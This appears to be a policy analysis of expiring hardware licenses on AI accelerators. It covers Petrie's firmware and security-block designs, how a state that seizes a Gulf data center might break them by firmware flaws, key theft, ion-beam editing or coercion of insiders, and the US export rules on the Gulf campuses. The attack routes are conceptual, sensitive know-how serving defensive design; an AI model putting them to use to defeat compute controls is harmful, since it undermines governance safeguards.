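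Accelerators lose value much faster than aircraft because newer ones do far more work for the same power. Russia's transport ministry was still willing to consider buying airliners more than twenty years old if the airlines could justify it. If an airliner is useful for twenty-five years and an accelerator for five, six idle months use up 2 percent of the airliner's useful life and 10 percent of the accelerator's. The true loss on the accelerator is larger because its first years are worth the most. Farm machines depend on the season, so a combine locked through the harvest loses its main work for the year.

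Obsolescence does not protect unlocked chips from seizure, because the state can use them at once, while they are still worth having.

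## Chip designs for expiring licenses, tested against a state that holds the chips

Once the licenses on a seized campus expire, the state's gain depends on the break time, meaning how long it takes to defeat the license checks. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. Petrie's two designs are detailed enough to show where a state would have to attack and whether it would have to repeat the work on every chip. The 2024 firmware design adds a license check to the software inside existing chips, while the 2025 security-block design builds thousands of checks into the circuits of new ones.

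### The firmware design

Petrie starts from secure boot, a common feature that keeps a chip from starting unless the chipmaker has signed its firmware. That firmware contains the license check and the issuer's public key. The scheme therefore depends on two secret keys, the issuer's for signing licenses and the chipmaker's for signing firmware. Anyone with the chipmaker's key could run the chips without licenses by signing firmware that doesn't check for them.

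An owner might also try to reload genuine firmware from before the license check existed. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. It also needs memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite, to hold its identity number and the record of used licenses. Otherwise one license could be reused forever, or unlock thousands of chips. Petrie rates these features highly important. He gives medium importance to signed reports of a chip's firmware version and license use, to extra meters whose readings the chip can compare, and to packaging that reveals or resists tampering.

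Nvidia's product brief suggests that the H100 already has the highly important features, but Petrie could not tell how much of its secure memory is free. He proposes recording used licenses in spare fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of them left. If every license used one fuse, a chip with fifty spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licenses that last more than a month on average. A shortage of fuses would therefore push the issuer toward longer licenses, which would give a state that seized the chips more time to use them before they expired. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh random number with each license request, as in the 2025 design.

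Petrie expects these measures to stop owners who copy licenses, forge them or go back to old firmware. He concedes that the design is open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He says interference with the wires that carry the meter's readings is difficult to prevent in general. He proposes no particular defense for the mechanism that halts the chip, because that defense would depend on how the chipmaker builds the mechanism. He concludes only that the design could make workarounds "unreliable or very expensive".

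### The security-block design

The 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, which Petrie calls security blocks. Each block keeps its own allowance of operations and needs its own license, which the issuer signs for a 128-bit random number that the block generates. The issuer's public key is part of the block's wiring, so nobody can overwrite it, and the block contains no secret worth extracting.

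Each block also performs a small task the chip needs, such as doing additions or sending data left or right according to the first bit of an address. When the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its task and the chip's results are wrong. In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker has to get around every block without damaging the chip. Elsewhere in the paper he says the attacker has to get around only "the majority" of blocks. The true number would depend on how much of the chip's work each block controls.

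The circuit that checks signatures has about 9,000 logic gates and takes up most of a block. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them. The blocks also have to send out their random numbers, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes per chip, so a campus of 100,000 accelerators would send out about a gigabyte at every renewal. This is a trivial amount, but the operator of an isolated data center may worry that other data could be sent out with it.

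These figures are estimates. Petrie reports no prototype, no test and no measurement of how much the blocks would slow a chip. He would put them where a short delay should not slow the chip, but he warns that they could complicate its layout and that a faulty block could lock out a legitimate owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the transistor budget "appears tight" once designers add protection against deliberate electrical faults and against leaks through power use. But a chip has room for larger blocks. Even if a hardened block took five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would use 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors. A more serious gap is that nobody has built a block and tried to break it.

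### What changes when the attacker is a state

Petrie assumes that a nation-state that attacks openly may have helped to design or manufacture chips, may know secret weaknesses in cryptography, and has experts and tools for physical work on chips. A state that has seized a campus also has the chips there to practice on, and perhaps some of the people who ran them. The owner can no longer inspect the chips or update their firmware.

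Several sources agree that chipmakers did not build today's security features to withstand a state that holds the chips. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these features typically aren't designed for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) makes the same point about trusted execution environments, the walled-off areas in which processors protect sensitive code and data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. A 2024 RAND report, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

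How long the chips would hold out depends largely on whether the state pays for a break once or again for each chip. As a rough formula, the break time in days is

R + nh / 24k

where R is the number of days spent on research, n is the number of chips the state wants, h is the hours of work on each chip, and k is the number of workstations running around the clock. An attack that consists only of software makes h so small that the research is nearly the whole cost. In a physical attack the second term can be much larger than the first.

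### Breaks that free the whole campus

A state facing the firmware design would probably try to alter the firmware first. To do this, it would need either the chipmaker's key or a flaw in a firmware version that the chips still accept. It would only have to find one of these once, and could then use it on every chip with that firmware.

Such flaws are not rare in comparable products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a series of successful attacks on SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors, as a warning that this kind of protection is hard to make robust.

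Normally the issuer can limit the damage. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that licensing can force owners to keep their chips updated, presumably because the issuer can refuse to license a chip with old firmware. But seized chips keep the firmware they had on the day of the seizure. If someone later finds a flaw in that version, the chipmaker can patch every chip except the seized ones, and the published patch may show the state's engineers where the flaw is. The firmware therefore has to be free of exploitable flaws for as long as the chips are worth having.

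The security-block design is much stronger here. A block doesn't run firmware, and it treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so altered firmware could at most keep licenses from arriving. The state would have to find a flaw in the block's own circuit. If it found one, every copy of the block on every chip would have the same flaw, and no update could repair it. Petrie relies on the circuit being small enough to check thoroughly, partly by mathematical proof.

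He also proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip. Suppose the state has a 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one kind within a year. With three kinds on every chip, it must find a flaw in each kind to run any chip, and its chance of doing so is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip instead, so that one successful attack unlocks only a fraction of them. If each of the three kinds protected a third of the campus, the state would have a 66 percent chance of unlocking at least a third. Putting all the kinds on every chip therefore protects the owner better, provided each kind controls something essential. The state's real chance would be higher than 2.7 percent, because designers who share tools and habits tend to make the same mistakes.

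O'Gara and colleagues add that chipmakers replace their products about every two years and can fix old vulnerabilities each time, so attackers have to start again. This helps protect the world's stock of chips but not a seized campus, whose chips stay the same.

### The signing key and the people around it

Stealing the signing key defeats both designs, at almost no cost per chip. The issuer would normally keep the key outside the host state, so seizing the campus wouldn't help the state get it. But the state could steal the key before the seizure, which would reduce its break time to almost zero.

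Protecting against key theft is up to the issuer. Petrie recommends keeping keys in hardened devices and requiring several independent parties to sign each license. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that on a campus with five equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only a fifth of the accelerators. If the issuer discovers a theft before the seizure, the firmware design has an advantage, because the chipmaker can put a new public key into the next update. A key wired into a security block is permanent, so that design resists tampering better but depends more on the issuer keeping its keys safe.

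A state might instead try to forge licenses by breaking the cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer. Petrie would therefore include some blocks that use other kinds of cryptography and some that use none. Each block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer. Each license lasts about a month and has to reproduce fifty of these bits, which the block picks at random. After five years, about a hundred licenses would have exposed half the bits, so a forger would have to guess about twenty-five of the fifty. That takes about 2<sup>25</sup> tries, and Petrie estimates that they would take about a year with a one-second delay built into each.

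This is the closest either paper comes to estimating break time, and the figure looks too high. It treats every selection as containing exactly twenty-five exposed bits, but some will contain many more. Averaging over all selections gives about 1.8 million tries, or three weeks, for one license on one block. Only old chips have this weakness. After one year, when a tenth of the bits are exposed, the same calculation gives about 300,000 years.

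A state gains much less by coercing the local staff than by stealing the key, because the staff don't have the key and any renewals they obtain end once the issuer learns what has happened. An employee of the issuer or the chipmaker would be a far more valuable target. Petrie mentions the danger that someone at the chipmaker might add a back door or prepare altered firmware, so a single act of bribery or blackmail could free every chip from licensing. Security blocks remove the value of targeting the people who sign firmware, but a state could still target the people who design the chip.

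*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. A host state without a chip industry would have difficulty arranging a back door, but an army that captured a chip factory might find chips that did not yet have their keys installed.

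### Physical work on single chips

A state with its own laboratories can open a chip, examine its circuits and sometimes change them with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits tiny amounts of material. It can also disturb the chip's power supply to try to make a check fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accepts that states can do this but argues that the attacks "do not scale", because editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the equipment is getting cheaper.

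How long a state would need to unlock many chips depends on the design. In the firmware design, it has to defeat only a few parts of each chip to get a working accelerator. Suppose a state needs six months to develop a method and then five hours to apply it to each chip. With fifty workstations, it could unlock 20,000 chips in another 83 days. If it instead had to defeat a thousand separate blocks on every chip, at fifteen minutes each, unlocking the same 20,000 chips with those workstations would take more than eleven years.

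A further obstacle is the risk of damaging the chip. If an engineer can disable one block without harming the chip 99 times out of 100, the chance of disabling a thousand blocks without harming it is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. A campus of 100,000 accelerators would yield about four working ones. If the engineer succeeds 999 times out of 1,000, the chance rises to 37 percent and the campus would yield about 37,000. So the strength of the design depends heavily on a success rate that nobody has measured. Petrie has reasons to expect a low rate. The features on advanced chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and he would put each check right beside the logic it controls, where a slip would ruin both. The calculation fails if the blocks share a weakness that lets one change disable many of them.

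The number of chips the state wants also matters. A state that only wanted to run finished models for its ministries, not train large ones, might be content with a few hundred. Physical work on that many chips is much more plausible, at least against the firmware design.

Another approach seals the accelerator inside a protective enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) combines such an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can refuse to run certain computations without an unexpired license. The paper requires the design to resist tampering by states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, emphasize that outsiders should be able to audit this processor. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*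 finds one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but also calls it a single point of failure. A state that learned to open the enclosure safely would still have to repeat the process for every chip, but only once per chip.

Such sensors may need electricity, and after a seizure the state controls the supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries, or enclosures whose natural irregularities generate a secret key that is lost if someone cuts into the enclosure. The enclosure must also let hundreds of watts of heat escape, and it may prevent technicians from repairing what is inside. If false alarms made one chip in a thousand destroy itself each year, the owner of a campus with 100,000 chips would lose a hundred annually. After a seizure, the state would lose a chip with each failed attempt at tampering. A state that holds a whole campus can lose many chips while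 it learns, so self-destruction helps most if the state's tampering method remains unreliable afterward.

### Using whatever still runs

A state could also leave the lock in place and rewrite its software to use the chip functions that still work without a license. It would pay the programmers once, and the result would run on the whole campus. In the firmware design, the chip stops all computing when the allowance runs out, so this works only if a program can avoid the check that compares the chip's meter with the allowance. Petrie suggests tying that check to frequent operations that are difficult to disable.

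Schemes that only slow unlicensed chips leave the state with more computing power than schemes that halt them. In the version that RAND described in 2024, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance, so 100,000 of them would still do the work of 1,000 licensed chips. O'Gara and colleagues mention limiting a single function, such as memory transfers, and leaving the rest intact, but programmers could try to work around such a limit. A limit on the links between chips looks especially weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. A gradual slowdown does less harm to an honest owner who has lost contact with the issuer, but a full halt protects better against seizure.

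With security blocks, the programmers would need a path through the chip that no block controls. Petrie would have auditors check the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path. If the auditors missed an uncontrolled path, the state could use it on all chips of that model, though probably only for some kinds of work and at a lower speed.

### Tamper evidence after the owner has left

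CNAS recommends tamper evidence, which lets an inspector see that someone has attacked a chip, as a fairly feasible next step toward chips that resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes tamper evidence as the right standard for governing states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material. A country that signs an agreement and then attacks its own chips risks discovery at the next inspection.

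This is deterrence by punishment, and it fails after an open seizure, when inspectors can't get in and the state has already publicly committed the larger offense. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access to data centers can often make up for immature technology, but a seizure removes that access, so the technology has to work alone.

Tamper evidence is more useful before a seizure than after it. A state that wants to break the license restrictions quickly after a seizure has good reason to practice beforehand, and an owner who still controls the site might notice that chips are missing or have been opened. The state could avoid this by practicing on chips of the same model bought elsewhere. If the state ever returned the campus, signs of tampering would also help the owner find altered chips.

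### How soon the designs could be ready

Petrie estimated that the firmware design would take three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and at best a year to deploy on new and existing chips. He thought the change was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some of its products in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to detect what kind of work it is doing. Two years after his estimate, no chipmaker is publicly known to have deployed the design on an accelerator.

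Hardware would take longer. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequately secure chips with eighteen months to four years of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another CNAS estimate, that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips had the feature. If the work began now, that would happen between 2032 and late 2034. The second delay matters less for protection against seizure than for a worldwide treaty, because an owner who fills a new campus with the first licensed chips doesn't have to wait for everyone else to replace theirs.

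Other assessments are more cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies off-switches like Petrie's as "requires R&D", its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It also quotes earlier researchers who called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". The RAND report called for more research into whether such mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's possession.

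Estimates of how long the sealed enclosure would take to develop vary with what they include. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the enclosure's proponents as expecting that strong physical security "could take several years" and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

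Researchers also disagree about where to put the effort. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider enforcement in hardware more robust, though slower to develop and deploy. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about the delay, since manufacturers keep producing chips without any such mechanism, and they find changes to the accelerator itself less promising than additions to existing chips. Their argument makes sense for export controls, where a weak lock on many chips may stop a good deal of smuggling. It is less persuasive for a data center that a state might seize, because a state that can break a weak lock in a few weeks gains nearly as much as it would if there were no lock.

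Most of these estimates cover how long a lock would take to build, and none covers how many months it would hold against a state. Independent teams could begin to measure this by attacking test versions with no time limit or need for secrecy. CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips. Until licensed hardware exists, an owner filling a campus with chips can get at most the firmware design, and only if the chipmaker agrees to write the firmware.

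## The Gulf campuses and the American rules that govern their chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building an AI campus that the American government announced as the largest outside the United States, and Saudi Arabia has plans on a similar scale. American companies expect to run a good deal of computing in both countries, where the governments could seize the chips by decree. Neither country is publicly known to have agreed to expiring licenses. The American government relies on export rules, which control who may buy and use the chips.

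### Who owns the campus in Abu Dhabi

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes ten square miles of data centers with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus needs power equal to about a quarter of current demand. G42, an Emirati AI company, was to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers.

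G42 is close to the government that might one day seize the data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service.

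Public accounts are vaguer about who owns the land and the chips. In 2025, Just Security cited reports that the UAE could buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies running data centers on the campus. It also raised the possibility that G42 would own everything and give the American companies an exclusive right to rent their part.

If an American company owns its accelerators, taking them is plainly confiscation. If it rents them from G42, G42 could end the lease and call the matter a contract dispute, and the issuer of the chip licenses would have to judge who was right before letting them lapse. The state would hardly need to seize G42's own chips, since the state's national security adviser already controls the company. It would also be harder to ask G42 to accept licenses that restrict chips it has paid for.

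In 2025 G42 began building the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster is expected to cost $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and in October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described them as almost finished. No public report seems to confirm that they were running by early December. The rating agency S&P expects the full gigawatt to take about three years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026). The campus's other 4 gigawatts are still only planned.

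In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that density, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 70,000. But by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, so for now there may be few chips in Abu Dhabi to seize.

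Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, the kingdom's counterpart to G42. Humain received the same approval as G42, for 35,000 chips, and at least some of them arrived in December 2025. S&P thinks Humain's projects could reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, with most of the Saudi growth coming late in the decade. As in the UAE, seizure is mainly a risk for American companies that install their own chips in the kingdom.

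### Why some writers fear a seizure

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned against building AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He expected the clusters then being planned to train and run AI more capable than people, and he wanted them built in the United States or close democratic allies. He argued that a dictatorship hosting them might steal the model weights, or physically seize the data centers to build and run such AI itself once the race became intense. He thought even an unspoken threat to do so would leave American AI at the mercy of the host's ruler.

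The 2025 essay in Just Security describes a more ordinary way that seizure could happen. The deals will take years to carry out, and bargaining power will shift in that time. Even if Washington kept its promises, Gulf governments might decide that AI had become too important to leave under someone else's control. The reported quotas would give the UAE more chips to seize each year without increasing the supply it risked losing. American companies would have 400,000 chips there after one year and 2 million after five, while the yearly delivery that Washington could withhold would stay at 500,000.

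Brookings is more concerned with influence than with confiscation. If a significant part of American AI depended on sites abroad, a host government could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and the companies could not leave quickly because moving is expensive. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan's chip factories. A host may also be able to legally compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. An expiring license would do little about either problem, because the host's leverage comes from the company's need for the site, and a company that obeys a legal order would still get its renewals.

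### Why the Gulf states might hold back

A Gulf government that seized a campus would probably lose its supply of new chips, nearly all of which come from Nvidia. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals, as EnterpriseAM points out. China had little to offer in 2025, when the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. Because AI chips become outdated quickly, a government without new ones would fall behind within a few years, even if it unlocked every chip it had seized.

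Seizing the chips would also put the UAE's money at risk. The American government values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42, G42's cloud division, is expanding a data center in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. Washington could freeze any of these assets. The UAE also depends on American forces for protection against Iran, and the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf".

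These are good reasons to think that a seizure is unlikely in the near future. But most of them depend on Washington being willing to punish a seizure, and because of the same ties, punishment would also hurt Americans. EnterpriseAM notes that Emirati investment in the AI companies and the influence of G42's American shareholders give the administration a strong incentive to keep allowing chip exports to the UAE. The later Just Security essay adds that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, before the chip approvals of November 2025. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced those approvals. After a seizure, the UAE could also use its money and connections to press for license renewals, especially if the American government issued the licenses.

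The threat to withhold chips is weakest in the situation Aschenbrenner feared. Losing later chips would hardly deter a ruler if Washington had already stopped deliveries, or if he believed that the next year of computing would settle everything. An expiring license could still deter him if his engineers could not break it within that year.

### Iran's strikes and the plan to disperse the campus

So far the damage to data centers in the Gulf has come from Iran, not the host governments. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings, interrupted the power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's armed forces had released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a potential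 target and showed a map of its supposed location. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

An expiring license does not protect a data center from being destroyed. Iran wanted to hurt the United States and the Gulf states that host American forces, not to use the chips, so it would have gained just as much from the strikes if every chip had carried a license.

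Licenses could even add to the harm from a strike. In Petrie's designs, a strike that cut the power to an undamaged hall would erase the current allowances, and the owner would need stored or newly issued licenses to start again. An issuer could give each site a reserve of licenses for this case, but a host state that seized the site would then get the reserve too.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing six unnamed sources, reported that the UAE was revising the project. Stargate UAE would go ahead at its existing site with better protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, air defenses against drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

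Dispersing the data centers would make it harder for Iran to destroy the whole project, but the UAE could still seize any of them. Defending the sites could give the UAE more control over them, since its forces would presumably be the guards. If those forces also came to rely on the data centers' computing power, the UAE would have more reason to seize a site in a crisis, but a lapsed license would also do it more harm.

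The war may also limit the number of American chips available to seize. Just Security's later essay estimates that building a data center in the UAE would become less profitable than building one in the United States under fairly mild assumptions: a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a yearly war-insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital spent. For a $30 billion cluster, that premium would be $150 million a year. Expiring licenses could not reduce the part of the premium that covers missile damage.

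### The July 2026 rule on sales to the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved the UAE into a favored group for many kinds of goods. The rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires an export license for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE, but it exempts certain buyers: Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a license or the bureau's approval. The bureau promised only a favorable review of applications involving MGX.

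The United States has not lifted its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE as a whole, though some commentators wrote as though it had. Just Security's later essay claimed that the administration had lifted them and that state-backed companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips. That is roughly true of G42 for the moment. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) had already pointed out the exception for advanced computing while other press reports were describing such hardware as license-free.

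The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau decides otherwise. If the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule doesn't define the phrase, and export control specialists told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such language. Becoming a U.S. company might mean registering in an American state, moving under an American parent company or selling a majority of the shares. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company.

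The Emirati state can now use G42's chips through a company that one of its own leaders controls. If a sale of that kind gave American investors control, the same chips would become foreign property on Emirati soil, and the state might later want to seize them.

The April deadline somewhat resembles the expiry of a chip license, but it affects only purchases. An accelerator that reached Abu Dhabi before the deadline would keep working after it. The exemption has also made it harder for Washington to require chip licenses, because it could have made them a condition of an export license, as the Commerce Department did with security and reporting requirements for the 2025 shipments. Washington could set such conditions for G42 again if the company had to reapply in April, and it can still set them for Humain, which buys under an export license.

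### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau's next rule, which the Commerce Department released on November 16, 2026, comes closer to governing installed chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best accelerators had been renting them in other countries. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the department said it wanted to keep remote computing from being used to get around its restrictions.

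According to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2026), exporters need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center that gives too much computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Linked data centers that share their work count together toward the threshold.

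A data center's owner or operator must also get authorization if, after the chips are delivered, the data center starts to provide this much computing to a restricted company. Owners or operators of data centers that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license.

The rule would still not stop an installed chip from working. It creates a legal duty for people and companies, which a government that had just confiscated a campus could ignore. The state might not even break the rule, which concerns customers from restricted countries. The UAE is not one, so running Emirati models on the seized chips would not count as restricted access. The rule would matter more if the state tried to rent the campus to Chinese companies, because businesses that might otherwise help would risk American penalties.

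### Tracking by Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it. The software reports which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It is unclear whether the new requirement applies to G42.

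Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip from outside. Nvidia has described it as "read-only telemetry," Parameter reports. After a seizure, it would still show the chips at their expected location until someone cut the connection. The software does give Nvidia a list of chips and their identities, which an issuer of expiring licenses would also need.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 a House committee approved a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism can be external to the chip, such as periodic visits by auditors. Rehman, who says she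 has no legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects an audit can hide the evidence beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former physicist who has designed chips, says that the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

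In early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Scott was the last of the congressional leaders and committee chairs whose approval it needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act's chances looked good. If it became law that month and the final text kept the committee's deadline, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

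The act would not stop an installed chip from working either. It would reveal where chips were but would not let anyone disable those that had been diverted, according to Infobae's summary of an interview that Foster gave to *MIT Technology Review*.

### Foster's plan for licenses to operate chips

Since at least May 2025, Foster has wanted both to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper license under the export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters noted that the second aim would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, addresses only the tracking.

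In November 2026 Foster announced that in 2027 he would propose licenses to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. This is the only one of these measures that might stop a chip already installed. Whether it would work after a seizure depends on details that Foster does not seem to have published.

The most important of these is whether the license expires. If the license were permanent, a seized chip that already had one would pass the check every time it started. A license that expired but was checked only at startup would let the state use the chips for as long as it kept them running. If the check applied only when a chip joined an outside network, the state could avoid it by keeping the campus offline. To protect against seizure, the bill would have to require something like Petrie's meter, which also stops chips that are running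 offline.

To protect against seizure, the bill would also have to let the issuer refuse renewal when a licensed chip is still in the right building but its owner has lost control of it by force. Foster's stated concern is smuggling to China, and a law written for that purpose might allow refusal only when a chip had left its approved country.

Foster's party, the Democrats, will have more power in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but too few in either chamber for the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Even if a law passed in 2027, many of Stargate UAE's first accelerators would probably be in place before it took effect. Their owners would have to add a license check by firmware update while they still controlled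 the chips, and G42 would have to agree to the update for the chips it owns.

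## What a state would gain by seizing a one-gigawatt campus: a worked example

Before seizing a campus, a state has to weigh what it could gain from the chips against what it would lose by taking them. An expiring license reduces the gain. A short calculation can estimate by how much, although some of the inputs are guesses.

### The formula

Let v be the campus's yearly rental value at the moment of seizure, which is what the chips would earn if rented out all year. Rents usually fall as newer chips appear. If they fall at a yearly rate d, the rental value after t years is ve<sup>−dt</sup>. A d of 0.3 means rents drop by about 26 percent a year. Adding up all future years gives v/d, which is what the chips would be worth to the state if they needed no license to run.

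With a license, the state has full use of the chips for the remaining term, r. After that they stop. At the break time, b, which is later than r, the state has a chance p of unlocking them, and unlocked chips recover a share f of their performance. The prize is then

(v/d)(1 − e<sup>−dr</sup>) + p × f × (v/d)e<sup>−db</sup>

less the cost of the attack.

Just Security reported that the 5-gigawatt Emirati campus could house up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 500,000 per gigawatt. Suppose that each chip rents for $1.50 an hour, so that v is about $6.6 billion, and that d is 0.3. If the chips needed no license, they would be worth $21.9 billion to the state. Suppose also that the state has an even chance of breaking the lock after eighteen months, and that doing so would recover 80 percent of the chips' performance. With thirty days left on the licenses, the state can expect to gain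 $0.5 billion from the remaining term and $5.6 billion from the possible break, or $6.1 billion in all. With a year left, it can expect $11.3 billion. The thirty-day license therefore reduces the state's expected gain by 72 percent, and the one-year license reduces it by 49 percent.

These sums leave out running costs. A cost model from Epoch AI, a research institute, implies an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year for a one-gigawatt American data center. The server maker Foxconn expects $1.3 billion for one filled with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The state would pay most of this only while the chips ran.

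### Prices in late 2026

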